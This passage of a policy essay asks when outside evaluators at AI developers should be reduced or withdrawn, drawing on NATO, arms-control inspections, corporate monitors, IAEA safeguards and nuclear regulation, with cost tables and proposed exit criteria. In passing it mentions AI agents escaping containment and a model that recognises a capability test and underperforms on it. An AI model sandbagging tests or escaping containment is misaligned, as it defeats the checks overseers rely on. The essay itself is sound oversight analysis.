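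NATO had general assets in its joint command and its habit of planning together. It also had specific assets for reducing mistrust among its own members, particularly of Germany. These included multinational forces and civilian control of armies. After 1990 NATO shed most of what it had built to fight a Soviet attack. It used the joint command to run a peacekeeping force in Bosnia, and extended its methods for building trust to former enemies through the Partnership for Peace programme. It had too few light, mobile forces and had to develop them. Wallander lists only the promise of collective defence and some deterrence as remaining assets against an outside threat.

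NATO is a single case, and Wallander says that others need to be studied, including institutions that failed. Much of her evidence comes from interviews with American officials, who had reason to think well of an alliance their country leads. *When NATO adapts* reports more mixed results, finding that the alliance adapts to crises, but often less than expected and only within limited periods. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) said that NATO had become better at multinational interventions just as the money, public support and suitable conflicts for them were running short.

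Then Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. NATO still had a joint command and a working process for making decisions, which its members would have struggled to build in a few weeks. That is a good argument for keeping an institution through a calm period. But some scholars, most prominently John Mearsheimer, think that NATO's expansion helped provoke Russia, in which case the alliance's search for a new purpose partly recreated its old enemy. Most Western governments reject this view, but there is no way to test what Russia would have done if NATO had not expanded.

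Wallander's distinction between general and specific assets applies quite easily to AI evaluators. Security clearances, rules on publication, a habit of talking frankly with engineers and the skill of reading agents' logs are general assets. A set of tests for one kind of escape, or a team that knows a single model family, is a specific asset. An organisation that mostly has tests for what frightened people in 2026 will have little to offer once that fear has gone. One that can work out what a developer's systems are doing should still be useful to a government worried about espionage, or to a developer worried about its own mistakes. It would also have more supporters when its budget came up for renewal.

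### A mandate tied to capability

American defence planners faced the same question about what to prepare for. During the Cold War they sized their forces largely against the Soviet Union. In 2001 the Pentagon's main planning document, the Quadrennial Defense Review, announced a move from "threat-based" to "capabilities-based" planning. Planners would think less about who an enemy might be or where a war might start, and more about how an enemy might fight. They would prepare for missiles or cyberattacks, for example, without knowing who would use them.

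The approach suits a world with no obvious enemy, but it makes it hard to judge how much military capability is enough. Without a particular army to measure against, planners can justify almost any purchase. The 2018 National Defense Strategy named China and Russia as the main concerns, so the United States returned at least partly to planning against specific adversaries.

Under a capability-based mandate for AI, outside evaluators would work at a developer as long as its models could do certain dangerous things, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without help. Nobody would have to show that a developer was reckless or a model hostile. This approach suits AI better than defence in one respect, because the same capability makes a model dangerous if its developer is careless, if the model is misaligned, if a thief copies it, or if an engineer enters the wrong setting. The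 capability also doesn't shrink when press coverage declines, so it should track the hazard better than public alarm does.

There are several problems, though:

- Capability isn't the same as hazard. A strong model in a well-built sandbox may be safer than a weaker one with access to the whole internet, so the mandate should also consider what a model is connected to.
- A fixed threshold covers more developers every year. If a company is two years behind the leader, it will cross the leader's current level in about two years, and evaluators are already scarce. By then, defences against that capability may have improved too.
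- Someone has to measure the capability, and a model that recognises the test might do worse on it deliberately.
- A threshold gives developers a reason to report results just below it, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did through their auditors.

The European Union's AI Act avoids some of the difficulty of measurement by using computing power as a stand-in. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can't easily fake that number, and regulators can apply the threshold without anyone agreeing on who the adversary is. But computing power is a crude guide to what a model can do, and it gets worse as developers learn to get more capability from less computing power.

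A capability mandate also leaves open how much oversight is enough, unless the list of capabilities is short and someone other than the evaluators controls it. With an open-ended list, evaluators could always find another ability to worry about, and the mandate would lead to the permanent threat inflation it was supposed to prevent. A legislature could require a public vote to add an item and make each item expire after a few years unless somebody argued for keeping it. Evaluators would then have to explain what harm a capability could still do, even if nobody had used it to hurt anyone that year.

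## When outside oversight should be reduced or ended

Permanent evaluators still require money and staff time, and still reduce the developer's secrecy to some extent, after the hazard has fallen. If they no longer prevent much harm, a developer that wants them to leave may be right. Developers and evaluators have described many of these burdens, and the evaluators' salaries may not be the largest.

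### What permanent access costs

An evaluator with employee-like access learns things that would be valuable to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that people on site also learn things nobody meant to show them, for example by overhearing a conversation. Developers can't just withhold their secrets, because evaluators may need information that developers regard as crucial intellectual property to judge a model's risk, as Reuters reported. One measure under discussion is for company employees to watch the evaluators at work, but that would take up still more staff time, and engineers might be less candid with a colleague listening.

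Charnock and colleagues reply that, under strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some respects be less of a risk than the company's own staff, who may be free to move directly to a competitor. But evaluators don't replace any staff, so they increase the number of people who know the company's secrets. Rotating evaluators to prevent capture increases that number further.

Thieves who can't break into a developer's systems may also target its evaluators. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that it called near-misses. In March, a researcher's web application lost its login protection, and attackers used it to steal a key to METR's account for public models. They ran up about $600,000 in usage over three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR found the theft hard to spot because its own researchers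 use models heavily. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems. These included a query tool that METR had exposed by mistake, which was connected to a database containing sensitive model data that didn't belong there. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no evidence that anyone had reached sensitive information in either incident.

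METR has since spent more on security. Evaluators who use company devices on company premises avoid much of this danger, so the incidents are a better argument against remote access than against embedded teams. Still, even a small chance of a leak matters when evaluators can access a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

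Hosting evaluators creates legal risks too. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An evaluator's notes could end up in court in the same way. As long as hosting is voluntary, a developer that hosts evaluators takes on a legal risk that its rivals can avoid by refusing.

Outside oversight also takes work. The company has to vet evaluators, equip them and answer their questions. Mowshowitz, discussing Amodei's second essay, called employee-like access "expensive and annoying" to provide, even for a well-meaning company, because it has intellectual property to protect. Charnock and colleagues expect the burden to be relatively greater for evaluators, since so few organisations are qualified. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which is two years of one person's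 work. In a calm period, this use of evaluators' time could be the most serious drawback, because an evaluator who spends 2029 at a developer with sound containment is unavailable to one with poor containment.

Delay is harder to estimate. According to Reuters, AI companies have presented outside evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing development. A team that works alongside the engineers doesn't have to delay anything, but it would if the company had to wait for a report before each release. A few weeks of delay could easily cost more than the team does.

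### Rules that outlive their purpose

In 1897 the United States created a Board of Tea Experts to set standards for imported tea, and federal tasters checked shipments against them. President Nixon tried to abolish the board in 1970, but Congress didn't do so until 1996, even though the government had long had general powers to keep out bad food. The board cost little and much of the tea trade supported it, so hardly anyone had a reason to fight it.

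Mandatory evaluators at AI companies could last for similar reasons. A bill of $20 million a year is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size but could bankrupt a start-up, so large developers might come to favor a rule that hurts their smaller competitors more. Companies also learn to satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law, alongside the policy it treats as the real one. An evaluator could spend years checking only the legal document and learn very little.

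Oversight can also do harm by slowing down useful work that was never very dangerous. Bova and colleagues call this over-regulation and model when it occurs. In their model, skipping precautions makes a company s times as fast but brings a risk r of a disaster that destroys its gains. If the cost of the precautions is small enough to ignore, companies are better off taking the risk whenever s(1 − r) is above 1, or equivalently when r is below 1 − 1/s. This threshold is 33% for a company that becomes 1.5 times as fast and 67% for one that becomes three times as fast.

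Those figures look absurdly high because this measure of what is good for society counts only the companies' own gains and losses, as if a disaster hurt nobody else. If other people could be harmed, the acceptable risk would be far lower, and Bova and colleagues accept that large harms to outsiders can justify more generous funding of regulators despite some over-regulation. Their broader warning, which doesn't depend on these figures, is that governments usually know little about a technology's risks until it is widespread and hard to control. Rules written early are therefore partly guesses, and some will turn out too strict.

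### Whether anything could count against it

Supporters of oversight can say that an AI agent's escape proves evaluators are needed, and that five years without incident shows the evaluators are doing their job. On that reasoning, no record could justify ending oversight, so no record can be evidence for keeping it either.

This objection is correct as a point about probability. Someone's confidence before seeing the evidence should equal the average of their possible confidence levels afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So if an incident would raise their confidence that oversight is needed, a year without one must lower it. Suppose someone is 60% confident that oversight is needed, thinks there is a 20% chance of an incident this year, and would be 80% confident after one. A year without an incident must then lower their confidence to 55%, because 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 55% =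 60%.

A careful supporter can accept this and say that quiet years under observation should lower confidence only slightly, as in the earlier example where two such years lowered an estimate from 50% to 48%. That is consistent, but a critic can still make the practical complaint that at that rate the evaluators might stay for decades. Opponents of oversight can make the same mistake in reverse, by treating a quiet year as evidence that there is no danger and an escape that does little damage as evidence that the company can cope.

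Both sides can avoid the mistake by agreeing in advance on an exit criterion, a condition under which oversight is reduced or ended. A criterion answers the objection only if a safe developer would probably meet it and a dangerous one probably wouldn't. "No serious incident for three years" is a poor criterion while evaluators are present, because a dangerous developer restrained by them would probably meet it too. "When AI is safe" is also a poor criterion, because nobody could tell when it had been met.

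Criteria can also be too demanding. Take the earlier containment test, which a low-hazard developer passes 90% of the time and a high-hazard one 20% of the time. If a developer has to pass several such tests, different enough for the results to be independent, the chances are:

| Tests the developer must pass | Low-hazard developer passes all | High-hazard developer passes all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% |
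| 2 | 81% | 4% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 35% | Almost never |

Two or three tests distinguish safe developers from high-hazard ones well. Requiring ten would keep evaluators at most of the safe companies for almost no benefit. The number of attempts allowed matters as much as the number of tests. A high-hazard developer that took the two-test version every quarter for three years would have a 39% chance of passing at least once, so the rules should limit attempts and count failures.

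Fixing the criteria in advance answers the logical objection, but people can still ignore them. Supporters of oversight could also change the criteria whenever a developer was about to meet them. Sometimes they would have good reason to, because a test designed for the agents of 2026 might be irrelevant to those of 2029. A reasonable compromise is to apply new criteria only from the next review, and to require a published reason and the approval of somebody other than the evaluators, whose jobs are at stake.

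### A break-even calculation

Suppose oversight of one developer costs $20 million a year and cuts the chance of a $10 billion loss by 30%. If p is the yearly chance of that loss without oversight, oversight prevents an average loss of p × 30% × $10 billion a year. That exceeds the cost of oversight when p is above 0.67%.

The inputs are invented, but $20 million is probably generous for the evaluators alone. For comparison, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026 to fund all its projects. The result depends heavily on how much good the evaluators do:

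| Cut in the chance of a loss | Unwatched yearly chance needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 0.67% |
| 60% | 0.33% |
| 90% | 0.22% |

A less effective team is worth its cost only if the developer is much more dangerous. Hidden costs also raise the break-even chance. If evaluators achieved the 30% cut but delayed products enough to cost another $100 million a year, the break-even chance would rise from 0.67% to 4%. If they instead added a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a leak that did $10 billion of damage, the break-even chance would rise to 1%.

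The answer is very different for someone who fears a much bigger disaster. With a loss of $1 trillion, the original team breaks even at a hazard of 0.0067% a year, and no record of quiet years could show that the hazard was that low. The calculation can't settle that dispute, but it shows that the two sides may disagree about the size of the loss rather than about the evaluators.

Removing outside evaluators also creates the possibility of having to bring them back. Suppose the hazard has fallen to 0.4% a year. The evaluators now prevent an average of $12 million in losses a year and cost $20 million, so removing them saves $8 million a year. But a new kind of model could raise the hazard to 5%. Without the evaluators, average losses would then be $150 million a year higher, a net cost of $130 million after subtracting the $20 million saved. Restarting, with new contracts, vetting and training,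 might cost another $20 million.

| Time before evaluators are working again | Cost of a jump in the hazard | Leaving pays if the yearly chance of a jump is below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $52.5 million | 15% |
| 1 year | $150 million | 5.3% |
| 2 years | $280 million | 2.9% |

The delay before oversight resumes includes the time it takes someone to notice that the hazard has risen, which could be most of the delay if no outsider is there. Getting useful access also takes time. Reuters reported that investigators at OpenAI in 2026 received a fuller set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps, even though the breach was already public and the company was cooperating. Keeping the legal agreements and permissions in place after evaluators leave would take a developer very little effort and would make their departure much safer.

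Oversight can usually be reduced without being ended. Suppose a small team costing $5 million a year could achieve a 15% cut, because it would find the most obvious faults in its first few weeks. It would break even at a hazard of 0.33%. Expanding it to the full team would cost another $15 million for another 15 percentage points, which is worthwhile only above 1%. At a hazard of 0.8%, the full team would cover its cost, but the small team would be better value. On these numbers, a smaller team becomes the better choice well before the hazard is low enough to justify ending oversight.

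### How other inspectors have stepped down

Inspectors in other fields have reduced their presence because a fixed date arrived, because of evidence about the party they inspected, or because a government changed its mind about the cost.

Inspections at Votkinsk, a Russian missile plant, ended on a date fixed in advance. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Votkinsk had assembled one of these, the SS-20, and still made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked much the same from outside. The treaty therefore allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live at the site and check what left the gates, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The inspections could continue for 13 years, or less if the plant stopped assembling missiles with that kind of stage. They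 ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, ten years after the two countries had finished destroying the banned missiles, and neither side had to prove that it had become trustworthy.

The Americans didn't leave Votkinsk in 2001, though. Another treaty, START, also gave them the right to monitor the plant, and they stayed until it expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, replaced permanent monitoring with notifications, serial numbers on missiles and short visits. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Inspectors at Votkinsk would probably never have seen that missile, because a different company had developed it.

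A fixed end date suited the inspections at Votkinsk because the inspectors were looking for the same few missiles in 2001 as in 1988, and because other monitoring continued. An AI developer will replace its models many times in 13 years. A fixed date is still useful for forcing a review, but it is a poor reason by itself to end oversight.

American prosecutors also use fixed terms. They sometimes settle a criminal case on condition that the company pays for an independent monitor, usually for two or three years. The Swedish telecoms company Ericsson accepted a monitor after a bribery case in 2019. The term was extended by a year, and the monitor certified the company's anti-corruption programme before leaving in 2024. Glencore, a commodities trader, pleaded guilty in 2022 to bribery and market manipulation and was due to have two monitors for three years. The Justice Department ended both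 arrangements in 2025, more than a year early.

In May 2025 the department's criminal division adopted a policy requiring prosecutors to weigh a monitor's expected benefits against its cost and burden on the company. They consider how likely serious crime is to recur, whether another regulator already oversees the company, and how good the company's own controls have become. These questions are sensible to ask about AI evaluators too. The policy also provides for fee limits, and for regular meetings to keep the monitor's work within scope. But the department applied the new approach to existing monitors as well as future ones, so how long a monitor stayed could depend on who was running the department as well as on what the monitor had found.

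The IAEA uses evidence to decide whether to reduce routine inspections in a state. If the state has accepted the Additional Protocol, the agency looks for any sign that the state has diverted declared nuclear material, misused a declared facility or hidden nuclear activity elsewhere. If it finds none after a full evaluation, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It can then introduce integrated safeguards, which involve fewer routine inspections and more random ones at short notice. Checks on spent fuel, usually three months apart, can become yearly.

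States therefore have to accept wider access before they get fewer inspections. South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in 2004, and that year the country disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. The IAEA didn't draw the broader conclusion for South Korea until 2008. It has now drawn that conclusion for about 70 states, and reconsiders it for each state every year. No state is publicly known to have diverted material while under integrated safeguards, though fewer inspections would also make a diversion harder to notice.

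This is probably the best model for AI oversight, but nobody can apply it fully yet. The broader conclusion includes a finding that nothing was left undeclared, which auditors can't yet guarantee at an AI company. A developer could still follow the same order by first opening all its training runs and agent logs to auditors and later asking for fewer visits.

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, adjusts its scrutiny of operating plants but never removes it. Its action matrix, in use since 2000, sorts reactors into five columns by inspection findings and performance figures. Every operating plant gets baseline inspections and has resident inspectors. Plants with worse results get additional inspections, and the NRC can shut down the worst. A plant moves back towards the baseline once inspectors confirm that it has fixed the problem. Scrutiny increases only after somebody finds a problem,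 so the baseline inspections must be able to find trouble at a plant that everyone thinks is doing well, which they failed to do at Davis-Besse.

There is now pressure to reduce that baseline. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to look for more efficient ways to inspect. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the agency's rules within 18 months, including changes to reactor oversight to "reduce unnecessary burdens". In the order, he complained that the agency had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without proper regard for the cost. That criticism may be fair, but it is about cost and applies to all plants, whatever their records. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that if the revision weakened oversight too much, years might pass before anyone could tell.

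### Thinning oversight to see whether it matters

Withdrawing evaluators from some lower-risk projects at random, as suggested earlier, could show whether their presence makes a difference. For example, a developer could split such projects into two groups, tell staff that evaluators would not visit one group for six months, and keep full logs for both. Reviewers who didn't know which group a project belonged to would then count minor breaches, such as agents with more permissions than the policy allowed. If both groups had similar numbers of breaches, the evaluators' presence was probably adding little deterrence on that kind of work.

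If 10% of watched projects and 20% of unwatched ones had a breach, the experiment would need about 200 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large developer might have that many, but there are far too few developers to do the same with whole companies. If an experimenter reduced oversight at three of six companies chosen at random, there would be 20 ways to choose the three. Even if those three then had the three worst records, that would happen by chance one time in 20. With two of five companies chosen, it would happen one time in ten.

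Even a well-run experiment would leave doubts. Engineers move between projects and take their habits with them, which would make the groups look more alike than they should. Staff who know that reviewers will read the logs later are still being watched. Lower-risk projects may also be a poor guide to the most advanced training run, where the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Nobody should randomly withdraw evaluators from that run to find out.

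Reducing oversight in stages avoids some of these problems. A team of six evaluators could shrink to four, then two, and return to six if minor breaches rose by an agreed amount. Each stage would have to outlast any deterrent effect left over from earlier oversight, or the company would mistake habits formed under that oversight for evidence that less was safe. Without a comparison group, though, a change in the breach rate could be due to a new model or a busy quarter. Stages are therefore better for limiting the damage from a wrong decision than for measuring what evaluators contribute.

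### Proposed exit criteria for AI developers

The following criteria are proposals, not existing rules, and the numbers are starting points for argument. A developer would have to meet all of them before its resident team was cut to a smaller baseline:

- The developer can name a change that lowered the hazard, such as removing agents' internet access, and evaluators have confirmed that the change is in place.
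- Two separate teams, using different methods and at least 20 working days each, have failed to get past its containment or monitoring. One of the tests came without warning. A failed attempt means waiting a year to try again.
- Over the previous year, evaluators and monitoring software together caught at least 80% of planted incidents.
- Minor breaches in a random sample of logs have fallen for four quarters in a row, and the sample covers projects that evaluators did not visit.
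- The developer has given evaluators a full list of its training runs and internal agents, and they have checked it against independent records such as the use of computing power.
- The developer keeps tamper-evident logs, and a funded team has a legal right to return within 30 days.

The fourth criterion may be too strict, since random variation can interrupt a real decline. A statistical test of the trend over two years might be fairer. The 80% figure in the third criterion is arbitrary. It could be lower for incidents that usually become public anyway, and higher for anything a model might be able to conceal.

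Oversight should automatically return to its previous level if the developer trains a substantially more capable model, gives its agents important new permissions or has a gap in its logs. A serious incident at another developer with similar systems should prompt a new test, but not the immediate return of the full oversight team, because this developer may not have the same weakness.

Ending baseline oversight as well would require stronger grounds. It could be justified if another body, such as a government inspectorate, had taken over the same work, or if evaluators had confirmed that the developer had stopped building or running the kind of system that made oversight necessary. For a company still training frontier models, a long run of good results would justify reducing oversight to a very small team but not ending it, because the next model could make those results out of date within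 months.
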